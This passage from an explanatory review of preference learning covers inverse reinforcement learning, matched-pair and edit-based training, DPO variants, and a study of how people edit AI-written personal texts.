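1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can be run to reproduce it. The shortest explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
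2. The habit explanation consists of that program and an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is close to the shortest possible.
3. Any explanation, including the right one, has a reversed twin with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. The two signs cancel out, and the twin is about as short as the original.
4. The right explanation is probably longer than the habit explanation, because it also has to specify where the person is biased and by how much.

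Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove the last step, since nobody has a formal definition of the right explanation. They argue that separating what people want from their biases takes information that behaviour doesn't contain. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they were willing to pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need an exact figure for every such bias. People also disagree about what is rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which some participants changed their minds about it after hearing an argument.

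One weakness of the argument is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the right explanation could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

The fourth step could also be wrong. The shortest description of every move a chess program would make is probably the program itself, including its goal of winning. If people are at all like that, the shortest program for Leo's behaviour already contains his goals. The habit explanation would then have to include those goals and add an instruction to ignore them, making it slightly longer than the right explanation. A prior based on simplicity typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of only ten bits would favour the right explanation by about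 1,000 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the gap in length is small, but a gap that is small compared with the millions of bits that describe a person can still change the odds greatly.

The reversed twin is harder to rule out. An engineer could describe Leo as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward, and the description would be neither odd nor much more complicated. It does no harm unless a machine treats the costs as rewards and tries to maximise them. The length of a program is poor evidence of whether higher numbers are better or worse for Leo.

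#### What assumptions about people can add

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a few such assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data. Even the modest assumption that people usually get closer to what they want than they would by chance is enough to rule out the Leo who hates the sea.

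Their example of a poker game shows what other evidence could help. Alice has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently. Instead of giving up her hand, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet so that they compare hands. Two exactly opposite reward functions could explain her call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win.

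If Alice were a computer program, someone could look at its code and see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when her chances are high or when they are low. This works only if the names in the code mean what they seem to mean, and human brains have no such labels. With a real Alice, we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would rely on many assumptions about people to interpret what we saw.

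Psychology can supply more specific assumptions. Suppose Leo stops at a bakery every morning, although he resolves every night not to. If the app assumes he is noisily rational, the stops are strong evidence that he wants the pastries. If it assumes that people give too much weight to immediate pleasures, it could infer that he would rather drive past. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to include this kind of bias and people's attitudes to risk in the learner's model. It also describes an attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn the biases from data, which ran into serious practical difficulties. Leo could also tell the app about his resolution.

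### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much its errors affect the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) study this for unlimited data in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A learner that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any error in that assumption, but one that assumes noisy rationality can tolerate much more. If Leo takes the best road at each junction more often than any other, the learner will infer a reward function that correctly identifies the best roads, even if his mistakes follow a quite different pattern from the one it assumes. The guarantee doesn't cover a habit like the bakery, where he takes the worse option most often.

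If the learner also has to correctly rank all the other ways of driving, it can be wrong only about λ. Misjudging λ stretches or shrinks all the differences in reward without changing the ranking. With little data, this error can still make the learner overconfident or underconfident.

Errors about the discount factor or about what actions lead to are more serious. Skalse and Abate show that if the learner makes either one, none of the usual models guarantees that it will identify the best actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the damage as a distance between the inferred reward and the true one, from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. Even the smallest error in the discount factor can produce a distance of 0.5, which means that the inferred reward has almost nothing to do with the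 true one.

For example, suppose the drive to the café is worth 900 points to Leo and the stop itself is worth −1,000. If his discount factor is 0.90, the stop counts for −900 when he sets out, and the two cancel. A learner that assumes 0.91 gets −910 for the stop and a total of −10, so it would predict that he avoids the café. With larger numbers, a smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

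The result depends on allowing reward functions that nobody really has, like the one about coffee. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the learner to more plausible ones might avoid the problem, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward function. Their theorems describe the worst case and don't show how often a learner would come close to it. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate summarise in their longer paper, wrong models of the demonstrator led to large errors, but better models reduced them.

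Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can lead to a reward function at almost the maximum distance from the true one, but such an error may matter little to the person. If Leo takes the coast 51% of the time and the learner estimates 49%, the learner gets his preference backwards. Their measure counts this as a complete reversal because it doesn't account for how strong a preference is, but Leo is so nearly indifferent that he would hardly mind.

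Ordinary gaps in knowledge may cause more trouble. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. Leo might think the motorway is closed for repairs, or his car might not be fit for high speeds. An app that didn't know this would record his choice of route as a love of the sea.

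### How far a few examples fall short

The theorems describe the most that behaviour can reveal, and a handful of examples reveals much less. Suppose the app has recorded ten trips on Leo's old map, nine of them along the coast. Its best estimate of s + t, the combined pull of the view and the free road, is 2.2 points, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 6. The trips give only a rough estimate of the total and no information about how much of it comes from the view and how much from the free road.

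Skalse and colleagues leave open how much information a small dataset contains. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses part of this question by showing how errors in the estimated behaviour affect the estimated reward. It also gives a lower bound on the error that no method can beat under the paper's assumptions. A separate problem is that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour leaves the rewards undetermined for situations that never come up, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms.

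For Ana's assistant, a single edit to a personal letter would therefore be better evidence about the condolence note than forty more edited reminders.

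## What does a matched pair leave unsaid?

An assistant that compares Ana's email with the draft she rejected has an advantage over an app that sees only which roads Leo took. The recipient, occasion and request are the same in both versions, so the assistant won't treat them as part of her style. If it had only the finished email, it might infer that she likes to write about reports.

### What a pair can isolate

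The advantage of a matched pair is easiest to see in pictures. Suppose an illustrator gives a system one drawing of a brown dog against a flat background. The flat background may be the illustrator's style and the brown the dog's real colour, or the brown may be the style and the real background may have been flat. Jones, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Customizing Text-to-Image Models with a Single Image Pair*, point out that a single image always mixes choices of style with choices of content. If the system also has the photograph the illustrator worked from, it can treat what the two images share as content and what differs as style.

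Their method, Pair Customization, does this with Stable Diffusion XL, a model that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It trains two LoRA add-ons, one for content and one for style:

1. The content add-on learns to reproduce the photograph.
2. The program switches on both add-ons and trains them to reproduce the drawing, but it adjusts only the style add-on. The content add-on already accounts for the dog, so the style add-on mainly has to learn what the illustrator changed.
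3. For new images, the program uses the style add-on alone.

In each layer of the model, the weights during step 2 are:

W = W₀ + B_content A_content + B_style A_style

W₀ contains the original weights. Each A determines which features of the layer's input an add-on responds to, and each B determines what the add-on does with them. The team fixes the two A matrices in advance so that their rows are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), and trains only the B matrices. The two add-ons therefore respond to different features, which makes it harder for the style add-on to pick up details of the dog.

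The standard method, DreamBooth LoRA, trains on the drawing alone. In the team's comparisons, it often changed a new subject's pose and colours, and for similar subjects it tended to reproduce the training image. Pair Customization kept more of the original image for the same amount of style. People preferred its images to each competing method's at least 60% of the time, with 400 judgements per comparison. Pair Customization still made mistakes, such as adding facial hair to a person.

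A pair alone doesn't produce this improvement. Concept Sliders, another method in the comparison, also used both images, but it trained a single add-on on them and in many cases still copied content from the training pair. Pair Customization did better because its designers built in the assumption that the shared part should stay and the difference should carry over. The team also made the pairs for its measurements by applying automatic effects to photographs, such as one that turns them into cartoons, so the images in each pair differed in little except style. If a human illustrator had drawn the second image and left out the dog's collar, the missing collar would have been part of the difference too.

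Huang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *PhotoDoodle*, use 30 to 50 pairs to teach a model how one artist decorates photographs without changing the photograph underneath. They first teach the model editing in general, using 3.5 million pairs of edited images. Each of the artist's pairs also comes with an instruction that specifies what to add, such as "Add pink star effect." The artist's pairs therefore mainly have to show how this artist draws a star.

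Researchers have used the same idea with text. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) discusses pairs that people create by making only the edits a document needs for a different label to fit it. For example, someone might turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one but leave the plot summary unchanged. Models trained on both versions appear to rely less on irrelevant words and to perform better on unfamiliar kinds of text.

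### Thirty-one explanations for one edit

Ana's pair is messier than a photograph and its cartoon version, because she made five changes at once:

- She removed the greeting, "Hi".
- She removed the pleasantry, "I hope you're well".
- She removed the hedging in "I just wanted to check whether" and "might".
- She turned a statement into a question.
- She cut the sign-off, "Best wishes".

She may have wanted all five changes, or only some of them, with the rest as side effects. Each change either mattered to her or didn't, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Excluding the one in which nothing mattered leaves 31 possible explanations for a single edit.

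Suppose the next draft has all the same features, but Ana keeps "Hi" and "Best wishes" and makes only the other three changes. If she always makes every change she wants, then she doesn't want the greeting or sign-off removed, which leaves 2³ − 1 = 7 explanations. If she sometimes forgets a change, the other 24 become less likely but stay possible. If the new draft had no sign-off, the assistant learns nothing about whether she wants sign-offs cut.

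Even 31 is a low count, because it is based on one list of five changes. Someone else might describe the whole edit as one change, "get to the point", or notice that "by Friday" became "for Friday".

The same difficulty arises in robotics. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a person who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the correction.

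One remedy, from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), is to assume that the person means to change only one feature at a time. This would cut Ana's 31 possible explanations to five, but she probably wanted several of the changes, and the assumption rules that out. It works better for a robot, because the person correcting the robot can change a different feature a moment later.

The real reason may also be missing from the learner's list of possible reasons. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes what happens when people correct something the robot has no feature for. If the robot learns equally from every correction, it changes how much weight it gives the features it does have, and learns things nobody meant to teach it. The paper proposes that the robot estimate how well its known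 features explain each correction, and learn less when they explain it badly.

Ngui and colleagues instead keep the robot's movement fixed and let the person rearrange a virtual scene until that movement is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the laptop must be the reason for the edit. In one test, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. When trained on corrections to the arm's movement, every model learned to avoid the area where the two objects had been. When trained on edits to the scene, one of the team's models learned to avoid the laptop itself, while two others avoided too wide an area. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so we don't yet know whether other people would move one thing at a time.

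### Pairs that differ in less

If extra differences cause the trouble, one solution is to make pairs with fewer of them. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues tried this with preference pairs in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). They argue that two answers to the same request usually differ in many irrelevant ways, and that training will use any difference that lowers the loss.

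The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answer 32,000 requests. GPT-4-turbo then revised each answer lightly to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. In one pair, the revision corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three. They compared these pairs with three other sets of pairs for the same requests. In the first, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two answers by Llama. The second used answers by other models that a judge had already ranked. In the third, GPT-4-turbo wrote a fresh answer, which they treated as better than Llama's.

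The team trained Llama on each set with several methods, including DPO and a new one called APO-zero. DPO is designed only to widen the gap between the two answers' probabilities, relative to where they started. APO-zero pushes the better answer's probability up and the worse one's down. The table shows how many percentage points each set added to Llama's score of about 41% on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. The last column gives the best result from any method on a later version of the test.

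| Preference pairs | DPO | APO-zero | Best method, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and a light revision | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Two of Llama's answers, ranked by a judge | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Two other models' answers, ranked by a judge | +1.10 | +0.80 | +4.80 |
| Llama's answer and a fresh one by GPT-4-turbo | −5.00 | −1.70 | +5.05 |

The fairest comparison is between the revised answers and the fresh ones, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the better answer in each pair in both sets. With APO-zero, Llama scored more than nine points higher when trained on the revisions than on the fresh answers. Training Llama simply to imitate the fresh answers raised its score by 2.45 points, so the harm apparently came from the many uncontrolled differences between them and Llama's answers, rather than from their quality.

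The case for revised pairs over judged ones is weaker. Judged pairs of Llama's own answers did much better with DPO and nearly as well on the later questions. On AlpacaEval, which a language model scores, they added up to 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for the revised pairs. These figures come from the best of 18 versions of each model saved during training, which inflates every method's score. The revisions also weren't very light. Turning one answer into the other took 1,108 single-character edits on average, compared with 1,258 for the judged pairs of Llama's answers, so each revised pair still left many possible explanations for why one answer was preferred.

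Later work found that the two answers in a pair can also be too similar. DPO can widen the gap between them while making both less likely, as long as the worse one falls further, and some third answer then becomes more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports training small models to prefer "No" to "Never" in reply to a single prompt. In one model, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Roughly, the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share cancels out, and what remains can point towards the opposite answer.

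In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar prevented the drop. This effect of similarity may help explain why the lightly revised pairs worked so much better with APO-zero, which explicitly raises the better answer's probability, than with DPO. But Razin and colleagues measured similarity by the model's internal representations, and overlap in wording was a poor guide to which pairs caused the problem, so a light edit is not necessarily risky.

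### The parts left alone

Ana needed "report", "ready" and "Friday" to ask her question, but she also kept her name at the end. She may like to sign her emails, or she may not have cared enough to delete three letters, and people do leave text they wouldn't have chosen.

Methods make different assumptions about what stays the same in a matched pair. Pair Customization and PhotoDoodle treat it as something to preserve. A model trained on Ana's finished email would also learn to sign emails "Ana", while a model trained only on the difference between the two emails would learn almost nothing about her signature, because both have it.

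Leaving part of an example unchanged can even make that part look irrelevant. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) examines what it calls incomplete edits. Suppose someone turns a favourable film review into an unfavourable one by changing "brilliant" to "dull", but leaves in "I've already seen it twice". That sentence now appears under both labels, so a model learns to treat it as irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. The paper shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that adding the revised texts can give worse results than leaving them out if people edit only a small share of what matters.

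### When the change applies

The condolence note to Maria raises the question of which emails Ana's changes apply to. If she could want each of the five changes in no emails, only in emails to Sam, or in every email, there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 explanations instead of 31.

Ngui and colleagues tested a rule that a robot had to avoid the laptop only while it carried an open cup. Corrections made with an open cup also fit the broader rule "always avoid the laptop", so the team added an equal number of examples in which the robot carried a closed cup and its position didn't matter. An older method had no information about whether the cup was open, so it learned the same rule for both cups. Two of the team's models learned almost without error that the robot didn't need to avoid the laptop when the cup was closed.

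For Ana, the equivalent of the closed cup is a draft she sends unchanged. If she sends a colleague a warm birthday message exactly as the assistant wrote it, that is some evidence that the changes she made for Sam don't apply there. A system that stores only edits doesn't keep this evidence.

### How far to go, and at what cost

Ana cut 22 words to eight, but that doesn't show whether the assistant should cut an eight-word draft to three. A model that imitates her finished email has a rough target length, while one that learns from the difference learns to shorten drafts but not how short to make them.

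In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) counted the bold headings in a small Llama model's answers, which averaged 5.9. After they trained the model to imitate answers with three headings, the average was 4.4. After they used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average was 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1. The pairs correctly showed that three headings were better than two, but nothing in them showed that 81 would be too many.

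In Pair Customization, too, a pair of images doesn't determine how strong the style should be. Somebody has to choose a number, and the program multiplies the effect of the style add-on by it when making an image. At zero, the image has none of the illustrator's style, and higher values make the style stronger. Jones and colleagues used 3 for many of their pictures.

Going further in the wanted direction can also harm something else the person cares about. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping their content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies without showing them the originals. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when users mentioned that they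 were sad.

Fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers trained two of the models on colder rewrites of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm rewrites were meant to keep the facts. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and the models may have picked up this habit from human writing. If the rewrites rarely showed warmth and accuracy in conflict, they gave the models little evidence about which to put first.

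Ana's first edit has the same gap, because she didn't have to choose between being brief and being clear. Suppose the assistant's next draft asks Sam for the report "with the corrected sales figures". Cutting those words would make the email shorter, but Sam might then send the wrong version.

### Better, or only less bad?

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also consider preference pairs in which even the better answer is worse than what the model usually writes. They imagine a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs that set answers worth 8 against answers worth 6. If training makes the 8s more likely, the model may get worse, even though every pair is correctly labelled.

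This can easily happen in practice. In the set of other models' answers, about 80% of the better answers came from models weaker than Llama. For such cases the team designed APO-down, which lowers the probability of both answers but lowers the worse one's further. It gave the best result on that set, a gain of 2.70 points. On the lightly revised pairs, where the better answers were mostly better than Llama's own, APO-down lowered the score by 1.05 points, while APO-zero raised it by 7.65. The developer has to know whether the better answers are better than the model's own, and can't tell from the pairs alone.

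Geng and colleagues later showed that the model in this example wouldn't have to get worse. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 across 11 tests and trained it with DPO on pairs of answers from weaker models. The better answers came from a model that scored 45.8, and the worse ones from a model that scored 34.3. The trained model's average rose to 59.3. In another experiment, DPO on pairs from weaker models raised a Llama model's average from 63.9 to 64.5, while imitating only the better answers lowered it to 56.1. The difference between two weak answers can therefore help improve a model even when imitating the better answer would make it worse.

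A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain this. If DPO training could run to perfection, the model would give an answer y to a request x with this probability:

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

Here π_ref is the model before training, π_w and π_l describe how often y appears among the better and worse answers, and β is the setting called α in the DPO loss earlier. Suppose answers are either good or poor, and β is 1. Before training, the model gives good answers 90% of the time, and good answers make up 80% of the better set and 60% of the worse set. The formula multiplies the model's 90% by 80/60, which gives 1.2, and its 10% of poor answers by 20/40, which gives 0.05. Scaling these two results to add up to 100% raises the share of good answers to 96%.

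If the worse answers come from the model itself, π_l and π_ref cancel when β is 1. The trained model then gives good answers exactly as often as the better set does, so it cannot improve on that set.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the better answer in each pair matters most, and that a bigger contrast between the two answers helps mainly because the better one then tends to be of higher quality. In their experiments, improving the better answers consistently helped, while changing the worse ones made little difference. Geng and colleagues found instead that the size of the contrast mattered most once the better answers were about as good as the model's own. They may disagree partly because they used different models and data. Contrast doesn't always help. In two of the 21 datasets that Geng and colleagues built by pairing answers from models of different sizes, both answers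 were much stronger than those of the model being trained, and training made that model worse.

A model that learned from the difference between the assistant's draft and Ana's email could write something better than either, if she really wants her emails to be shorter and more direct.

### Why she made the change

Ana may have shortened the draft because Sam is busy, because she had already asked him twice, or because padding annoys her. The first reason would also apply to messages to other busy colleagues, the second only to reminders, and the third to nearly everything she writes.

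In *RubricOpt*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stated reason changes what a model learns from the same pairs. For part of the training, they added written criteria for what to prefer and avoid, then removed the criteria before testing the model. On 7,253 pairs, they compared the directions in which training pushed the model's weights with and without the criteria. The cosine similarity was only 0.74 to 0.79, so the criteria clearly changed what the model learned. Some test results improved and others got worse, depending on the model and the data.

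Other researchers have tried to work out the reason for a change from the two versions of a text. They call the writer's goal in making the change an edit intention. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) compares 24 schemes for labelling these intentions. A typical scheme separates surface edits, such as corrections to grammar and formatting, from edits that change the meaning, such as adding information, correcting facts and removing redundancy.

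Researchers usually apply a scheme by matching the sentences in the two versions, marking what changed and having people label each change. For *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022), crowdworkers labelled 4,018 edits from 559 revised documents. The researchers then trained a classifier on those labels and used it to label a much larger collection.

Automatic labelling is unreliable in the published tests. *Re3* (2024) tested how well the language model Llama 2 70B could identify the purpose of 8,937 edits. When given both versions of a sentence, the model often mislabelled edits as improvements to clarity and missed many edits to facts or evidence. It also did poorly on rarer purposes. The model dates from 2023, and current ones would probably do better.

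The labels treated as correct usually come from readers rather than the writer, so a better model wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Researchers check these labels by measuring how often annotators agree, but annotators can agree on a plausible purpose that the writer never had. Lan and colleagues also note that most studies assign one intention to each edit, although a writer may have several.

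The labels are also too broad to show what Ana would want next. Annotators would probably label her edit as simplification, because she removed redundant words. Even if they all agreed and the label was correct, it wouldn't show whether she cut the words because Sam is busy or because she dislikes padding. Some collections include editors' comments on their changes or authors' replies to reviewers, which can record the reason directly, but Ana sent her email without explaining her edit.

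## Do people's own edits show what they want?

When Ana doesn't give a reason for her edits, a learning system has only the words she changed and the words she kept. Most methods assume that she didn't want the words she changed and that she approved of the words she kept. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) turns this assumption into a training rule for a model that drafts medical notes. Training lowers the probability of words the clinician deleted or replaced, raises the probability of words the clinician added, and reinforces words the clinician left alone.

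In their example, "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". A program lines up the two sentences and finds that "patient" and "aspirin" survived. The loss for each word depends on p, the probability that the model gives it:

loss for a wanted word = −log p

loss for an unwanted word = −log(1 − p)

If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a word the clinician kept and 2.30 for one the clinician deleted. Under this rule, Ana's edit counts against "Hi" and in favour of "report", "Friday" and her name at the end. But people also change passages that were fine, and leave in phrases they would never have written.

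### Changes that don't criticise the draft

Suppose an assistant drafts a reminder and Ana adds "The board meets at three." The assistant couldn't have known about the meeting, so leaving it out wasn't a mistake. A model fine-tuned on many edits like this one could learn to invent meetings.

Clinicians often make such edits. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues studied notes that a commercial product drafted by listening to 30,000 patient visits. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input didn't support. The clinician may have seen a test result or spoken to a colleague.

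Real edits of this kind are private, so the team had GPT-5.5 edit drafts of hospital summaries to match what clinicians had written about the same patients. Three small models fine-tuned on these edits covered more of what clinicians record, but also made more unsupported claims. One model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When GPT-5.5 undid the unsupported changes before training, the models kept much of the improvement in coverage and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. For eight patients, they found the original model's summary better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. The summary from the model trained on filtered edits was at least as good as the original model's for nine.

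The team also tried to remove edits that reflected one clinician's taste. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on whether an edit was a matter of taste in only 13 of 25 cases, and the three experts who looked at each edit were unanimous in only 16. Ana's assistant would have to make the same distinction, but to learn her taste rather than filter it out.

### Wedding vows from a model's draft

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* is the best test of whether people approve of what they leave unchanged when they edit. Baumler, Bao and colleagues recruited 100 people online and analysed the 81 who finished the study and edited at least one draft. Each participant chose six of eight kinds of personal writing, such as wedding vows, apologies and letters of condolence, and wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the participant's list of invented details into a draft of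 about 150 words, and the participant spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like their own writing.

The researchers measured style with LUAR, the embedding that places texts by the same writer close together. They compared each edited text with the participant's unassisted texts and with other texts by the model. The table gives their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

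| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the participant's unassisted writing, after editing compared with before | 0.55 |
| Similarity to the model's writing, after editing compared with before | −0.41 |
| Edited text's similarity to the participant's unassisted writing, compared with its similarity to the model's | −1.43 |
| Participants' ratings of how well a text represents their style, edited compared with unassisted | 0.01 |

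Editing moved the texts toward the participants' own style, but they were still closer to the model's. On tasks where participants gave personal style the highest importance, average similarity to their own writing rose from 0.51 to 0.56 and similarity to the model's fell from 0.73 to 0.69, which closed about 40% of the gap between the two.

The edits were also personal. They moved each text closer to its editor's own unassisted writing than to other people's, so participants weren't just making the drafts sound generally human. But what they left in was much the same for everyone, and an edited text still resembled other participants' edited texts more than it resembled its own editor's unassisted writing (g = 1.14).

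LUAR is not fully reliable on these texts. Given one unassisted text, it picked out the same person's other text from 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. Baumler and colleagues also had to compare texts written for different purposes. A person's apology may differ in style from their wedding vows, so the study may have underestimated how well the edited texts matched. But a second embedding gave the same pattern, and the AI-text detector Pangram also rated the edited texts as less machine-like than the drafts.

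The participants themselves thought the edited texts represented their style better than the original drafts did, and just as well as the texts they had written alone. The correlation between their ratings and LUAR's scores was only 0.24. When asked how they would like to do such writing in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit a draft, 20 chose to write alone and three chose to use the draft as it was.

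### What people changed and what they left

The edited texts had about five times as many contractions as the drafts. Participants changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help", and some switched to British spelling or added religious language. One cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others added stock phrases, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives", so not everyone was trying to remove clichés. Participants said they had corrected facts in about 31% of the edited texts, which isn't a matter of style.

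Participants were less thorough with the model's verbal habits. They removed 23% of the 254 em dashes in the drafts. "Exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared about 20 to 50 times in the model's texts and at most once in the unassisted ones. The model's texts were 2.9 times as long in total, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Participants had 15 to 30 chances to remove each of these words and did so about twice. They removed every "dive" and "endeavor", but each appeared fewer than ten times.

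Some edits matched the writer's style partly by being careless. One participant added two lines that included the typo "anotjer" and had no spaces after the commas. This raised the text's similarity to the participant's unassisted writing from 0.57 to 0.80. Correcting the spelling and spacing lowered it to 0.70. The participant had also left out the space after all six commas in their unassisted writing, so the missing spaces may have been a habit or even a choice.

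### Why did they stop there?

Participants may have stopped editing once the text was good enough. Texts with more changed characters moved further towards the writer's own style. On tasks where participants gave style the highest importance, editing reduced similarity to the model's writing by 0.039, about twice as much as on other tasks. But their texts moved no further towards their own style on those tasks, so caring more about style only partly helped. Nobody was going to receive these apologies, and people might work harder on one they had to send.

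The draft may also have changed what they thought sounded right, an effect known as anchoring. *PREDICT* (2024), an earlier paper from the team behind PROSE, warns that editing "unduly influences the user's writing", so its test has the user and the assistant write separately. But in the version Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues describe, GPT-4o plays the user, so the test can't show how strongly a draft influences a person.

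A third possibility is that people can't see parts of their own style. Many have heard that em dashes are a sign of AI writing, but fewer would suspect the word "understanding". The word counts fit this explanation, but they would look the same if participants had noticed the word and didn't mind it.

Finally, participants may have been satisfied with the result. That would explain their ratings and why most wanted to work this way again. LUAR may be measuring features participants don't consider part of their voice.

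People's approval of a text after the fact is weaker evidence of what they want than it seems. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and explain their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One praised the swapped answer for being "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. The participants were judging unfamiliar text they had no stake in, and they would presumably notice a swap in something personal, such as their own wedding vows. Still, if people can defend an answer they just rejected, they could easily defend a phrase they merely failed to delete.

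Different experiments could separate the four explanations:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited effort | Pay people to keep editing, or have them send the text to a real recipient | More of the model's style disappears |
| Anchoring | Give people drafts in different styles for the same task | The final texts still differ according to the draft, and people rate them all as equally their own |
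| Style the writer can't see | Point out what remains of the model's style | People say it doesn't sound like them and remove it |
| Satisfaction | Weeks later, offer the edited text and one the person wrote alone for the same task, without labels | People choose the edited text, even after someone points out the model's habits in it |

The results could still be hard to interpret. Highlighting a phrase as typical of AI may make people dislike it, and Baumler and colleagues worry that such a tool would impose on people a definition of sounding like themselves. Someone who accepts the model's phrasing for a year because of anchoring may also come to like it. Wu cites research in which people who didn't notice that their choice had been swapped for another later made choices consistent with the swapped one.

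### Which text should a system aim for?

If people prefer their edited texts, their unassisted writing is the wrong target. Optimizing a system for the highest LUAR score could lead it to put typos such as "anotjer" into someone's anniversary message. A low score would also be hard to interpret, because the assistant could have either failed to learn Ana's style or learned how she would like to write.

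If effort, anchoring or blindness to style explains the result, the edited text is the worse target. Ana's edited emails would contain many of the model's phrases, and training on them would teach the model to treat those phrases as hers. Under the rule from Yao and colleagues, every "exploring" she was too busy to delete would make the next one more likely. The model's phrases that people leave in are also similar from person to person, so a company that trained one model on everybody's edits could make its customers sound more alike.

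The explanations differ mainly in how they account for the words people leave unchanged. When Ana replaces "assistance" with "help", she has at least noticed the word and made a decision, whichever explanation is right. A learner should therefore give more weight to the words she changes than to the words she leaves unchanged, and very little weight to unchanged words in a long draft that she sent within seconds.

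The assistant could also compare Ana's edited emails with ones she wrote alone, and she could say which she prefers where they differ. She probably has years of emails from before she had an assistant, so she wouldn't need to write new ones from scratch. Having to do so would defeat the purpose of the assistant, and the participants found writing alone somewhat more effort than editing. Her readers may matter too, since the recipient of a personal letter might notice traces of the model that its writer missed, as Baumler and colleagues point out.

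### Simulated people edit differently

The tests of CIPHER, PROSE and POPI mostly used language models in place of human users. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou checked whether people would give the same results. An assistant based on GPT-4o summarised Wikipedia articles, and the user revised each summary for an audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. One version of the assistant did not learn from the revisions, another had up to five earlier pairs of drafts and revisions in its prompt, and a third kept a running list of inferred preferences.

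When GPT-4o also played the user, both learning versions did better after a single example than the version that learned nothing, but they didn't improve over the remaining articles. When 30 people revised ten summaries each, the version with earlier pairs in its prompt didn't improve significantly. The version with a list did improve, but only eight people had used it, and all of them seemed to be just cutting sentences. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither kind of learning helped people enough to justify the extra computation.

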